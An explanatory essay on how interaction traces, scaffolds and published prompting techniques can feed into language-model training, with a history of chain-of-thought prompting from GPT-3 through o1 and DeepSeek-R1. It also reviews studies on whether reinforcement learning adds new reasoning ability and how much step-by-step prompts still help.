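# How the use of AI tools feeds back into model training: interaction data, scaffolds and prompting techniques

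## How use of an AI tool can improve the model beneath it

An AI tool is a program that applies a trained model to a particular job, such as writing code, answering customers or searching scientific papers. Many builders of such tools do not train the model themselves but send requests to a general-purpose language model that a company like OpenAI, Anthropic or Google maintains and that many other tools also use. People who use a tool leave records of what they asked for and what they corrected, and people who build one work out programs and prompts that get better answers from the model. Model developers can train on these records, programs and prompts. When they do, the model improves for everyone who uses it, including people who use it for other jobs.

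Some builders of AI tools welcome the possibility that use of their tools will improve the underlying model. It is a problem for builders who want to help with one kind of work without speeding up AI in general. How serious the problem is depends on how training works.

### How a model gets its abilities

A language model's abilities lie in its weights, the numbers that set the strength of the connections in its neural network. Training changes the weights, but ordinary use does not. If a user corrects a model mid-conversation, the correction affects the rest of that conversation because it is part of the text the model processes. The weights stay the same for the next user unless someone trains the model on the correction.

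Developers train a model in stages. In pretraining, the model processes a very large amount of text and adjusts its weights to predict what comes next. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of chips, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey of the field by more than 100 experts. The result is a base model, which has broad knowledge but tends to continue a user's text when the user wants it to follow an instruction.

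All training after pretraining is called post-training. Fine-tuning continues the training on a smaller set of chosen examples, such as questions paired with good answers, and shifts the model's outputs towards them. In reinforcement learning (RL), the model produces outputs, a person or a program scores each one, and the training makes high-scoring outputs more likely. This requires no example answers. In mathematics and programming, the score can come from an automatic check of the result. Developers often prefer to use on-policy data for RL, meaning outputs from the version of the model they are training, because the scores then address mistakes the model still makes. RL is also the main way to produce reasoning models, which write out their reasoning steps at length (a chain-of-thought) before they answer, without being asked.

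Distillation trains a "student" model to reproduce the outputs of a "teacher". It can require little data; the *International AI Safety Report 2026* mentions capable models that researchers fine-tuned on as few as 1,000 examples from a stronger one. The report also notes that distillation cannot directly advance the state of the art, since a better teacher has to exist first. That limit applies to copying another model, but a developer can also use a model as its own teacher by giving it more help, such as search results, several attempts or a round of criticism. The student then learns to do alone what it could previously do only with assistance, and many tools supply this kind of assistance.

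According to the survey, gains in capability since the start of 2025 have come increasingly from post-training and from extra computing power at the time of use, whereas earlier gains came largely from bigger models and more pretraining. This matters for AI tools because records of their use, and methods for getting better answers, can be used in post-training.

An AI tool consists of an underlying model and whatever surrounds it. The underlying model is a general-purpose model, usually one that has already gone through post-training rather than a base model. For instance, GPT-5 is a model, while ChatGPT is a system that adds a chat interface, web access and other components. The scaffold, or harness, is the part of a tool that prompts the model in several steps, gives it tools or manages its memory. A developer who improves the underlying model improves every tool that runs on it, whereas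 a builder who improves a scaffold improves only one.

### Differential capability development

The wish to strengthen some abilities and not others is older than language models. In *Existential Risks*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2002) argued that probably nobody can prevent the development of a feasible technology with large commercial potential, but that people can influence how fast various technologies arrive, and perhaps in what order. Bostrom therefore proposed differential technological development, which means slowing down dangerous technologies and speeding up beneficial ones, especially those that reduce the hazards of others. For example, vaccines and diagnostics should come before biological weapons spread. Bostrom considered developments that help attack and defence equally to be mostly neutral for security. He included superintelligence among the technologies worth having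 early because it could help against other risks, although he granted that it carried dangers of its own.

Twenty years later, Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues (2022) recast the idea in *Differential technology development* as a principle for governments and others who can influence innovation. Their example was low-emission technology, which lowers a risk that other technologies create. They proposed looking for other technologies related in this way and changing their relative timing.

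More recent proposals apply the idea within AI. In *AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025), the research organisation Forethought argued for speeding up three groups of applications: tools for judgement, such as forecasting and fact-checking; tools for coordination, such as automated negotiation; and tools for specific dangers, including the automation of AI safety research. Forethought doubts that anyone could bring a key application forward by decades. It thinks months are realistic, and sometimes years, and that months could be enough to put a protection in place before the danger arrives. Its later series, *Design sketches for a more sensible world* (2026), describes particular products, including a search box that returns forecasts and a tool that traces where a claim came from.

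Differential capability development, in its strict form, means building AI abilities that help with chosen complex work while adding as little as possible to general AI progress. The second condition is fairly easy to meet when the new ability sits in an interface or a private database, but harder when it is trained into the model's weights. Training a model to read clinical trials more carefully changes the same weights it uses to read contracts or the logs of a machine-learning experiment, so some of the care may carry over. Forethought's undated note *International AI projects should promote differential AI development* proposes encouraging abilities such as forecasting and policy analysis while restricting mainly the ability to do AI research and development, because automating that work could make progress extremely fast. The risks it lists include a related difficulty, that third parties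 could fine-tune a permitted model into a prohibited one.

Forethought advises people who want to speed up a useful application to curate specialised datasets, to collect working notes and conversations for future training, and to build scaffolds, partly because a good scaffold can produce more good data. A developer of general-purpose models could use all of these methods. Yet Forethought's *Appendices to AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025) lists only two ways that a tool remote from AI research, such as negotiation software, might change the pace of AI: hype, which attracts investment, and the movement of talented people from one area to another. It does not list feedback into training, which would be a third way.

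### Three routes into the weights

Suppose a small charity builds an assistant for reviewing medical literature and runs it on a commercial general-purpose model. A physiotherapist asks whether supervised exercise keeps back pain from returning. The assistant retrieves twelve papers and writes a summary, wrongly reporting that one trial found fewer relapses after a year. The trial found fewer relapses at six weeks and no difference at a year. The physiotherapist points this out, the assistant rewrites the paragraph, and the physiotherapist copies the new version into a set of notes.

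**Traces as training data.** The record of that exchange, called a trace, contains the question, the retrieved passages, the wrong summary, the correction, the rewrite and the fact that the user copied it. If the trace reaches a model developer who may train on it, the developer can use it in several ways. They can fine-tune a model on the original question and passages, with the rewritten paragraph as the answer. They can also treat the two paragraphs as a preference, since an expert rejected one and kept the other, and use many thousands of such pairs to train a scoring program for RL. Or they can turn the question into an exercise that the model attempts afresh many times, with an automatic check that uses the physiotherapist's correction to reward attempts that report the one-year result correctly.

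*Understanding Usage and Engagement in AI-Powered Scientific Research Tools* (Haddad, Bareket and colleagues, 2026) presents 258,935 queries and 432,059 clicks and similar actions from Asta, a literature assistant run by the Allen Institute for AI. The data covers February to August 2025 and comes from users who opted in to sharing their activity. Users gave a thumbs up or down on fewer than 2% of the tool's reports. Clicks through to a paper better predicted whether a user would come back, so the researchers used them as their main sign of success. A developer who wanted to train on such logs would likewise have to infer most of the approval and disapproval from behaviour. Some of the queries are detailed, with users pasting in whole paragraphs of their drafts or asking for help interpreting their own experimental results. The researchers released the data to help with the design and evaluation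 of research assistants, but it could also be useful for training.

**Scaffolds distilled into weights.** Suppose the charity adds a loop to its assistant. The model writes a draft, lists the draft's faults, searches for anything missing, revises, and checks the citations. The loop catches the six-week error before the physiotherapist sees it, but every answer now takes several calls to the model. A developer can avoid the extra calls by running the loop on thousands of questions, with no users involved, and training a model to go straight from each question to the loop's final answer.

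Asai, He and colleagues (2024) did nearly this with *OpenScholar*, a working literature assistant. Its loop allows up to three sentences of criticism per draft, and the model revises once for each. On GPT-4o the loop cost about five cents a question, against one cent for a single answer with retrieved papers. The team made training data by running the loop on Llama 3.1 70B, an open model from Meta, with questions generated from the abstracts of 10,000 papers. The same model then compared each final version with its first draft and rated the draft higher about 20% of the time, often because the revisions had made the text worse or more repetitive. The team kept the better version only if it scored at least 4.5 out of 5 both for organisation and for factual and citation accuracy. They then trained the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B on 130,000 examples, half scientific and half general. Some examples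 covered the intermediate steps of criticising a draft and revising it, so the small model was trained to run the loop as well as to write the final answer directly.

On computer science questions, the small model scored 46.7 for correctness with retrieved papers alone, and 51.1 after training and with the full loop. Asai and colleagues credit the training with part of the gain, but these two scores do not separate its effect from the loop's. The 70B model, which they had not trained, also rose from 48.5 to 52.5 when it moved from plain retrieval to the loop. The case shows that a tool's scaffold can generate training data at scale, but it is weaker evidence of how much of the benefit training transfers to the model's weights.

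**Prompting techniques as training targets.** The last route is through published prompting techniques, which a model developer can use without a tool's logs or code. Suppose an engineer at the charity finds that telling the model to quote the supporting sentence from the paper before making each claim prevents most errors of the six-week kind, and describes this in a blog post. A model developer reads the post, finds that the instruction also helps with contracts and financial reports, and generates a large set of answers with it in the prompt. The developer then trains the model on those answers with the instruction removed, or uses RL to reward answers whose quotations support their claims. After this training, the model quotes before making claims in every tool that runs on it, without being asked. The best-known example of a prompting technique that became a training target is chain-of-thought,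 which people first requested in prompts.

The routes differ in how much control a builder has. A contract can forbid training on traces. A builder can keep a scaffold's code private, although the prompts it sends still pass through the servers of the company hosting the underlying model. A builder cannot take back a technique after publishing it. Bostrom made the general point in 2002 that once many people share a technology, stopping its further spread becomes extremely hard.

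### What decides whether general AI benefits

How much a tool has contributed to AI progress beyond its own purpose depends on the answers to four questions. Did its data or technique reach someone who trains a general-purpose model? How did that data or technique become a training target? Did the model improve at anything beyond the tool's own task? Would that improvement have come as soon without the tool?

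A good deal of training improves the tool without changing the model beneath it. Asai and colleagues also trained two small models, of 110 million and 340 million parameters, that only find and rank passages from papers. The charity could train a similar ranker on its users' clicks without improving a chatbot. Outsiders often cannot tell what a large developer used in training. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes transparency about training data as limited and inconsistent, so much of the evidence comes from company statements and terms of service.

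Having the data is also not enough. Someone has to decide what counts as a better output before stored traces can change the model's weights, and that choice affects what the model learns. Training it to imitate the physiotherapist's corrected paragraph might teach it little more than the result of one trial. RL on thousands of questions about follow-up periods is more likely to teach it to check those periods routinely. With either method, the training target will include any mistakes the user made, and even experts misread papers.

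Only tests on other tasks can show whether a gain is general. The scores for OpenScholar come from questions about scientific literature, so they don't show whether the trained model became better or worse at anything else.

The hardest thing to establish is what would have happened anyway. Forethought raises this doubt about the benefits of building tools: the market may soon supply the same application, better models may make the work obsolete, or automation may make it trivially easy to repeat. The doubt also applies to unwanted effects. If the model developer was about to pay specialists to write the same corrections, the charity's traces brought the improvement forward by a few weeks at most. But Forethought's case for building helpful tools depends on the claim that small differences in timing can matter a great deal, and a builder who accepts that claim must also apply it to the tool's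 unwanted effects on the underlying model.

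## Chain-of-thought: from a prompting trick to trained reasoning

Users of GPT-3 found chain-of-thought prompting in July 2020, a year and a half before researchers at Google gave it that name. GPT-3 was a base model, OpenAI's newest at the time, and people used it through OpenAI's test programme or through AI Dungeon, a text-adventure game that ran on a version of it. Gwern recounts in *NN Inner Monologue* that GPT-3 failed most simple arithmetic problems, such as multiplication, when users asked for the answer outright. Users could get it to solve them by setting up a conversation in which a fictional character worked through the steps. Gwern's *GPT 3* describes one version in which the character was Holo, a wolf-girl from an anime series.

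*You can probably amplify GPT3 directly* (Robertson, 2020), a post on the forum LessWrong, describes a similar experiment. Robertson tried to get GPT-3 to add up a list of numbers by recursion, handling one item and then applying the same procedure to the rest. Robertson asked the model how to do it, helped it past a bad explanation of the first step, and then ran two copies, one to return the first number on the list and the other to keep the running total. This worked, although the model struggled with larger additions and Robertson had to rerun two replies that were not answers. A commenter warned that in demonstrations like these a person may do much of the work unnoticed by putting it into the prompt.

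A language model generates text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, with one pass through its network for each. If the first token of the reply has to be the answer, the whole calculation must fit into a single pass. Writing out the steps helps because it gives the model more passes and leaves intermediate results in the text, where later passes can use them. Gwern adds that if each of $n$ steps succeeds with probability $P$, the whole calculation succeeds with probability $P^n$, so raising the reliability of each step in a five-step problem from 90% to 99% increases the success rate from 59% to 95%. Gwern guesses that GPT-3 did not write out steps by default because people rarely show their working in the text it learned from, which made a bare answer the more likely continuation.

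The early dialogues needed a person at every turn. In *Prompt Programming for Large Language Models*, Reynolds and McDonell (2021), who credited Robertson and another user called KaryoKleptid, replaced the person with a general phrase: "Let's solve this problem by splitting it into steps." When they asked GPT-3 for f(f(3)), where f(x) = x × x, it wrote out steps and correctly found that f(3) is 9, but then failed to square the 9 and answered 27 instead of 81. Reynolds and McDonell offered this as an illustration of the format, and they published accuracy scores only for translation from French. They had shown that a fixed phrase could make the model write out steps, but not that the steps improved its answers.

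Later that year, *Show Your Work* (Nye, Andreassen and colleagues, 2021) supplied some of the missing evidence. Nye and colleagues trained models to write intermediate results into a "scratchpad" before answering, which dramatically improved accuracy on tasks ranging from long addition to working out what a computer program would do. By the end of 2021, then, models had been trained to write out intermediate steps, though only for narrow exercises.

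*Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2022) named the method and tested it widely. The prompt included eight solved problems, each with its reasoning written out between the question and the answer. On GSM8K, a benchmark of school maths word problems, this raised the score of Google's largest model, PaLM, from about 18% to 57%. The previous best was 55%, from a version of GPT-3 fine-tuned for the task, with a second model to check its answers. Only models with around 100 billion parameters or more improved. Smaller ones wrote fluent but illogical steps and did worse than with ordinary prompts.

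Further tests narrowed down the cause. When Wei and colleagues had the model write a row of dots the same length as the equation it needed, accuracy hardly changed, so extra computation alone did not explain the gain. Reasoning written after the answer did not help either, which fits Reynolds and McDonell's warning that a model that has already given an answer will only produce reasoning that justifies it. Writing just the equation helped with problems of one or two steps, but not much with GSM8K. Wei's team also read 50 correct solutions from another Google model, LaMDA, and found that the reasoning was sound in all but two.

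A few months later, *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners* (Kojima et al., 2022) showed that the worked examples were unnecessary. Adding only "Let's think step by step" before the answer raised the accuracy of a later version of GPT-3 on GSM8K from about 10% to 41%. Gains this large were specific to models of that period, which seldom reasoned at length unless asked.

### From prompts to training data

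Researchers trained models on written solutions before chain-of-thought prompting existed. Wei and colleagues cite a 2017 project that trained a model from scratch to write its steps in ordinary language, and a 2021 project that fine-tuned a pretrained model to do so. This was expensive because people had to write a large number of good solutions. Chain-of-thought prompting offered a way around the expense, since a model could write the solutions instead.

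*STaR* (Self-Taught Reasoner; Zelikman et al., 2022) turned that possibility into a loop. It needs a large set of questions with known answers but only a handful of worked solutions. Suppose a baker fills four trays with six rolls each and sells nine, and the question is how many rolls are left. The dataset contains the answer, 15, but not the working.

1. The prompt shows the model a few solved problems with their working, followed by the question about the baker. Suppose the model writes that 4 + 6 = 10 and 10 − 9 = 1, so the answer is 1.
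2. A program compares this with the known answer and discards the attempt. If the model had reached 15, the program would have kept its working for training.
3. The program asks again, with the answer 15 in the prompt as a hint. The model now writes that four trays of six make 24 rolls, and that selling nine leaves 15.
4. The program removes the hint and fine-tunes the model on the question followed by the new working, together with all the solutions that succeeded without help. The improved model then goes back to the first step.

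The hint matters because without it the model would train only on problems it could already solve. But the loop checks only the final answer, so bad reasoning that reaches the right answer by luck also becomes training data. Zelikman and colleagues found this especially troublesome for questions with two possible answers, where guessing succeeds half the time. The loop also needs a model that can already reason a little. It did not work with GPT-2, the predecessor of GPT-3, even on arithmetic. *EpiCaR* (2026), which uses STaR as a baseline, notes that the loop also often damages a model's calibration, so that its confidence becomes a poorer guide to whether it is right.

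STaR trained a model on one kind of problem at a time, whereas Google's Flan project used written reasoning to train general-purpose models. In *Scaling Instruction-Finetuned Language Models* (2022), Chung, Hou and colleagues fine-tuned PaLM and several other models on 1,836 tasks phrased as instructions, and included nine datasets of chains of thought written by people. Fine-tuning without those nine datasets made the models worse at step-by-step reasoning, while including them made the models better, even on reasoning benchmarks that were not in the training data. By 2023, according to Gwern, training on model-written reasoning had become standard practice and accounted for large gains in capability.

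### o1 and DeepSeek-R1

In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, a model that reasons at length before every answer. The company described the training only in outline, in passages that Willison (2024), in *Notes on OpenAI’s new o1 chain-of-thought models*, quotes. Large-scale RL taught the model to refine its chain-of-thought, to notice mistakes and to try another approach when one was failing. Accuracy rose with more RL, and also with more time spent reasoning on each question. On competition mathematics o1 scored six times as high as GPT-4o, an OpenAI model without this training, according to Breunig, in *What exactly are “reasoning” and “thinking” models?*

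OpenAI hid the raw reasoning from users and cited competitive advantage as one reason. Willison took this to mean that the company did not want others to train on reasoning it had paid to develop. Outsiders therefore had to guess at the method until January 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek published a detailed account of two models, R1-Zero and R1.

DeepSeek trained R1-Zero by applying RL directly to a base model, DeepSeek-V3-Base, with no example solutions. One part of the reward was for accuracy, which a program checked by comparing a maths answer with the known result or running the model's code against tests. The other part rewarded the model for placing its reasoning between one pair of markers and its answer between another. Neither part depended on the quality of individual reasoning steps.

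The training algorithm was group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which DeepSeek had introduced a year earlier. For each question the model writes a group of $G$ answers, which earn rewards $r_1$ to $r_G$. Each answer then has an "advantage", a number that sets how strongly the training pushes the model towards that answer or away from it:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

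Suppose two of eight answers are correct, and a correct answer scores 1 and a wrong one 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each correct answer has an advantage of about +1.73 and each wrong answer about −0.58. Every token in an answer gets that answer's advantage, so training makes all the working in a correct answer more likely, including any useless or wrong steps. If all eight answers are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question. Like STaR, GRPO therefore needs a model that succeeds some of the time.

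In DeepSeek's first report, R1-Zero's score on AIME 2024, a difficult mathematics competition for American school students, rose from 15.6% before reinforcement learning to 71.0% after it. Its answers also grew steadily longer during training, although it was not rewarded for length.

R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed languages. To make R1, the model intended for users, DeepSeek first fine-tuned the base model on several thousand long worked solutions and then applied RL. It used the resulting model to help produce about 800,000 examples for another round of fine-tuning, and finished with more RL. R1 reached 79.8% on the same competition. The several thousand worked solutions came partly from prompting models, either with a long chain-of-thought as an example or with a direct request for detailed answers that included reflection and checking. Human annotators then cleaned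 up the results.

Breunig observed in April 2025 that reasoning models were far ahead in mathematics and programming, where a program can check the result, but only slightly ahead elsewhere. On English literature exams, o1 scored about the same as models without reasoning training. Breunig concluded that RL for subjects without automatic checks would need more human judgement than any company could afford to buy. Companies with many users would therefore have an advantage, because ordinary use supplies some of that judgement.

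### New ability or more reliable ability

DeepSeek described reflection and verification as behaviours that emerged during RL. Later in 2025, Yue and colleagues at Tsinghua University disputed that such training gives a model new abilities, in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* They measured pass@k, the share of problems a model solves at least once in $k$ attempts. Models trained with RL did better than their base models with one attempt per problem, but with many attempts the base models caught up and often overtook them.

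A hypothetical example shows how RL can improve a model's results with one attempt but worsen them with many. Suppose the base model has a 5% chance of solving each of ten problems in one attempt. With 64 attempts, its chance of solving a given problem at least once is $1 - 0.95^{64}$, or 96%. Now suppose RL raises the one-attempt chance to 60% on nine of the problems but reduces it to zero on the tenth, because the model varies its approach less. The average with one attempt rises to 54%, but the trained model can't solve more than 90% of the problems, however many attempts it gets. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) cites several other studies that found this loss of diversity. *NeuReasoner* (2026) describes the effect as "distribution sharpening", meaning that RL concentrates probability on reasoning that the base model could already write.

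A small experiment tests this directly. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) selects 29 GSM8K problems that Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a small mathematics model, failed before RL and solved afterwards. Given 64 more attempts at each problem, the version without RL was right 24% of the time on average and solved all 29 at least once. GSM8K is easy by present standards, and the model had already specialised in mathematics, so the result may not carry over to hard problems. Counting final answers also gives the base model credit for lucky guesses.

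Wang, Dravid and colleagues (2026), in *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data*, traced much of the change to the first few characters of a reply. Without changing the weights of a base model, Olmo-3-7B, they forced its replies to open with a full stop, a blank line and the word "Okay", then let it continue freely. Accuracy on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition-style problems, rose from 42% to 78%, compared with 75% for a version trained with RL. When the researchers ran RL on the base model themselves, the probability of this opening rose from 0.14 to 0.65, and after the first two tokens the models before and after RL predicted mostly the same next tokens. The opening also made replies longer, but length does not explain the gain, since some other openings produced replies twice as long and scored below the model's normal performance.

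Wang and colleagues studied RL applied directly to a base model. They caution that longer training pipelines may add abilities that no opening can bring out. They also found no opening that worked for Meta's Llama-3.1-8B. Other groups had reported that RL does little for Llama models, which makes sense if RL mainly amplifies what a model already does.

The replies to Yue and colleagues mostly concern problems at the edge of what a model can do. According to *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a survey, the current consensus follows 2025 work by Zhang and colleagues in holding that RL improves selection where the base model already succeeds and may produce new behaviour where it only just fails. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) proposes that RL makes simple skills more reliable, and that reliable skills can combine into long solutions the base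 model would never have completed. If each of $n$ steps succeeds with probability $P$, the whole solution succeeds with probability $P^n$. At 70% per step, a model completes a twenty-step solution about once in 1,250 attempts; at 97%, it succeeds more than half the time. With a hundred steps at 70%, the base model would in practice never succeed, and whether it already had the ability depends largely on how "ability" is defined.

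Evidence from inside the models is mixed on whether RL creates new reasoning abilities. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) identifies some internal features that RL appears to have created and others that it only strengthened. One of the new features responds to the standard phrase for announcing a final answer and another to "we can write", so at least some of them look more like conventions of presentation than new reasoning abilities. A third, which responds to the opening words of a plan, such as "identify the condition", is a better candidate for a new ability. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* also reports that 2,000 more training steps after an apparent plateau raised accuracy from 30% to 41%, and describes this as a modest but real improvement in reasoning. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* concludes that, on hard competition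 problems, RL contributes a few decisions that the base model would not make.

Most of these results support Yue and colleagues' view for short training on moderately difficult problems, but they leave open the possibility that models gain new abilities when training is long or the problems are hard. The distinction offers limited reassurance to someone worried about general AI progress, because a model that solves a problem on its first attempt is far more useful than one that needs sixty, especially when the user cannot tell which of the sixty is right.

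### What would have happened without the prompt

The history so far suggests that people who experimented with prompts showed AI companies what to train models to do. Willison called o1 an extension of the "think step by step" trick, and quotes Jason Wei, first author on the 2022 chain-of-thought prompting paper, who by then was at OpenAI and had worked on o1. Prompting also contributed training data directly. STaR used a chain-of-thought prompt to generate its data, and DeepSeek used similar prompts to generate some of R1's.

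R1-Zero is evidence against this, because it learned to reason at length without example solutions. If written reasoning leads to more correct answers, then RL that rewards correct answers should produce it, whether or not anyone has ever typed "let's think step by step". On this view, the prompt was an early demonstration of behavior that RL would have produced as soon as companies ran it at scale.

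R1-Zero is a weaker test of that view than it appears, because RL improved reasoning that the model was already being prompted to produce. During training, DeepSeek placed every question in a fixed template saying that the assistant first thinks through its reasoning and then gives the answer. The template did not prescribe a method such as reflection or checking, but it was a chain-of-thought prompt, and the format reward reinforced it.

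*Reasoning Models Weren't Born in 2024* points out that the base model, DeepSeek-V3-Base, had already learned from large amounts of mathematics, code and chain-of-thought text. It also describes tests by Sea AI Lab, a research group in Singapore, which found that several base models corrected their own mistakes before any RL. In another experiment, a Qwen mathematics model gained 21 points on MATH-500 from RL with random rewards, compared with 29 points with real ones. Random rewards carry no information about which answers are right, so most of that gain must have come from habits the model already had.

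Some of those habits come from reasoning that developers generated on purpose. In the data for Olmo-3-7B's mid-training, a late stage of pretraining, Wang and colleagues found that 83% of the synthetic reasoning examples open with "Okay". To test whether this explained the word's effect, they replaced "okay" with "chicken" throughout a sample of the data and repeated the training. Opening a reply with "Chicken" then led to reasoning, and accuracy with that opening rose from 2.4% to 37.2%. They also replaced "step by step" with "duck duck goose". After training on the edited text, the instruction "Think duck duck goose" scored 17%, up from 6%, while "Think step by step" scored 15%. The wording of the instruction matters less than the text it appeared with in the training data. When developers fill that data with chain-of-thought examples, they strengthen the same response that early users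 had to elicit from GPT-3 with prompts.

R1-Zero therefore can't show what RL would have found without chain-of-thought research. A fair test would need a base model whose training text predates that research, a prompt that does not mention reasoning, and a reward for the final answer alone. GPT-3 learned from ordinary text, before anyone was producing synthetic reasoning in bulk, and it could still work in steps when a user set up the right conversation. This suggests that RL would have had some ability to build on. But if Gwern is right that such a model tries to answer immediately by default, RL would have had few step-by-step solutions to reward at first, and progress might have been slow until someone thought of asking for them.

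Someone would almost certainly have discovered chain-of-thought prompting even if the GPT-3 users had not. Researchers were training models to write out solutions in 2017, and Gwern lists several groups that rediscovered the prompting method after those users. The users' discovery therefore probably changed the timing very little. The papers of 2022 are more likely to have made a difference, because they measured the gain on many tasks and showed that a large model could produce its own training examples cheaply. They could have saved AI companies months, or perhaps longer, but no evidence shows how much time.

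## How much asking for step-by-step reasoning still adds

If a model has learned in training to write out its reasoning by default, asking for step-by-step reasoning should barely change its answers. *When do you need Chain-of-Thought Prompting for ChatGPT?* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2023) reported an early sign of this in ChatGPT, about four months after its release. ChatGPT was given twelve sets of reasoning questions in three forms: the question alone, the question followed by a cue for an immediate answer (such as "Therefore, the answer (arabic numerals) is"), and the question with "Let's think step by step". The paper compares the results with GPT-3's scores for the last two forms. The table shows accuracy, in per cent, on four of the twelve sets.

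| Task | GPT-3, answer cue | GPT-3, step by step | ChatGPT, question alone | ChatGPT, answer cue | ChatGPT, step by step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school maths problems) | 10.4 | 40.7 | 75.8 | 44.0 | 74.4 |
| MultiArith (easier arithmetic) | 17.7 | 78.7 | 91.8 | 79.0 | 96.0 |
| Joining the last letters of words | 0.2 | 57.6 | 2.6 | 1.0 | 70.4 |
| Tracking swapped objects | 31.3 | 52.4 | 27.7 | 30.7 | 58.9 |

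Asking ChatGPT to reason step by step no longer helped on GSM8K, because it wrote out its steps anyway. The instruction still made a large difference on the letter and object puzzles, where ChatGPT usually answered without writing out steps.

Chen and colleagues hypothesized that OpenAI had trained ChatGPT on arithmetic datasets together with chain-of-thought instructions, so that the model reasoned in steps whenever a question looked like arithmetic. They had some indirect support, since OpenAI wrote in its GPT-4 technical report that it had mixed GSM8K's training questions into that model's data. But a broader explanation fits the scores equally well. ChatGPT could have learned to reason in steps from worked mathematics of all kinds without ever seeing those datasets, whereas few people write out the steps for joining the last letters of words.

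The answer cue pushed ChatGPT towards answering at once, and its accuracy on GSM8K fell to 44.0%. Step-by-step reasoning raised accuracy about 30 points above that, the same gain as for GPT-3. ChatGPT still benefited from writing out the steps, although it no longer needed the instruction to do so. On MultiArith, the gain shrank from 61 points for GPT-3 to 17 for ChatGPT, partly because ChatGPT already scored 79% with the cue.

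By 2025 researchers were also asking this question about reasoning models. In *Prompting Science Report 2* (2025), Meincke and colleagues at the Wharton School asked each question 25 times per condition, with and without a request for step-by-step reasoning. *Spontaneous reasoning reorders language models' gains from chain-of-thought* (Ariel, Hadad and colleagues, 2026) summarises their result as showing that the request helped models without built-in reasoning, especially older or smaller ones, but made a negligible difference to dedicated reasoning models.

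Despite its title, *You Don't Need Prompt Engineering Anymore* (Khan, 2025) reports gains from a plain request for step-by-step reasoning in all three OpenAI models tested. On 100 GSM8K problems, the request raised GPT-4o-mini's score from 86% to 91%, GPT-4o's from 88% to 93% and GPT-5's from 97% to 99%. On a fuller run of 1,317 problems, it raised GPT-5's score from 94.00% to 96.36%, removing 39% of the errors. Khan gave each model each problem only once per prompt, so the results do not show how much the scores would vary between runs.

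The "prompting inversion" in Khan's subtitle concerns a more elaborate prompt, which told the model to act as a "pure mathematical reasoning engine" and to use no common sense. On GPT-4o, it beat the plain request for step-by-step reasoning by 97% to 93%. In the fuller run on GPT-5, it scored the same as the question alone, while the plain request still added a little. The elaborate prompt's rules caused some of the errors. In one, GPT-5 took "two times older" to mean three times the age.

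### Requested and forced answers

The gain from chain-of-thought prompting is the model's accuracy when asked to reason step by step minus its accuracy when it answers directly. In 16 of the 20 published comparisons that Ariel and colleagues examined, nothing stopped the model from reasoning in the answers that were meant to be direct. When it did, the baseline already included part of the effect being measured.

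To find out how much this matters, they put every question to each model in three ways. One prompt asked the model to think step by step. For what they call a requested answer, the prompt asked for only the final answer, without any working. For a forced answer, they used that same prompt but also wrote the opening of the reply themselves, up to the start of the answer box. They then stopped the model after at most 16 more tokens, which is enough for a number but not for much of a calculation.

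One question asked what number to multiply 10 by to divide it by 2/3. The correct answer is 3/2. When asked for only the final answer, a Qwen model wrote an 84-token reply that first explained how to divide by a fraction. Its forced answer, 10 × 3/2, took 12 tokens and was wrong. With chain-of-thought, it wrote 218 tokens and answered correctly.

The main panel consisted of 29 open-weight models (models anyone can download and run) from five families: Gemma, Llama, Mistral, Phi and Qwen. The largest had 35 billion parameters. The questions came from three benchmarks: GSM8K, MATH-500 (only the questions with numerical answers) and BIG-Bench Hard (a collection of logic and language tasks). Because small changes in wording can change a score, the researchers averaged each model's results over 24 randomly drawn prompt templates. They also switched off any built-in reasoning mode.

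The researchers counted an answer as long if it exceeded 16 tokens. When the prompt asked for a direct answer, on average 43% of answers were long on GSM8K, 43% on MATH-500 and 32% on BIG-Bench Hard. Individual models ranged from 0% to 100% on GSM8K. In a separate mathematics test, the researchers added the instruction "Do not show any working under any circumstances", and the models still gave long answers a third of the time. When the prompt contained no instruction about working, almost every answer on GSM8K was long.

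A long answer may not contain reasoning, since a model can also pad its reply by restating the question. Ariel and colleagues therefore used another language model to label whether 2,525 of the requested answers contained a reasoning step, and checked a sample of the labels against two human raters. It labeled 63% of the long answers on GSM8K, 68% on MATH-500 and 44% on BIG-Bench Hard as containing one, but at most 1% of the short answers. Multiplying these figures by the shares of long answers suggests that the models reasoned in roughly 27%, 29% and 14% of the cases where the prompt had asked for the answer alone.

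The extra writing improved accuracy. On MATH-500, long requested answers were correct 38.0% of the time, compared with 17.7% for forced answers to the same questions and 46.9% for answers with chain-of-thought. When the researchers reworded the request, models reasoned more or less often and their accuracy rose or fell accordingly, while the accuracy of forced answers hardly changed.

The gap between the two baselines was wide even for Qwen4-Max, Alibaba's commercial flagship and the study's strongest model. With its reasoning mode off, it gave long answers to 79% of the MATH-500 questions, and all 80 of its long mathematics answers in the sample contained reasoning. Chain-of-thought prompting raised its accuracy by 2.7 points over its requested answers and by 16.0 points over its forced ones. The smaller gain understates how much written reasoning helps this model, because the model was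 already writing out its reasoning without being asked to.

A short formula connects the two gains. Let $C$ be accuracy with chain-of-thought, $F$ accuracy on forced answers, and $w$ the share of requested answers that are long. Suppose that long requested answers are as accurate as chain-of-thought answers, and short ones as accurate as forced answers. Accuracy on requested answers is then

$$R = wC + (1-w)F$$

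and the gain over requested answers is

$$C - R = (1-w)(C-F)$$

The requested gain should equal the forced gain multiplied by one minus the share of long answers. For Qwen4-Max, this is 16.0 × (1 − 0.79), or about 3.4 points, close to the measured 2.7. Its long answers therefore account for most of the difference between the two gains.

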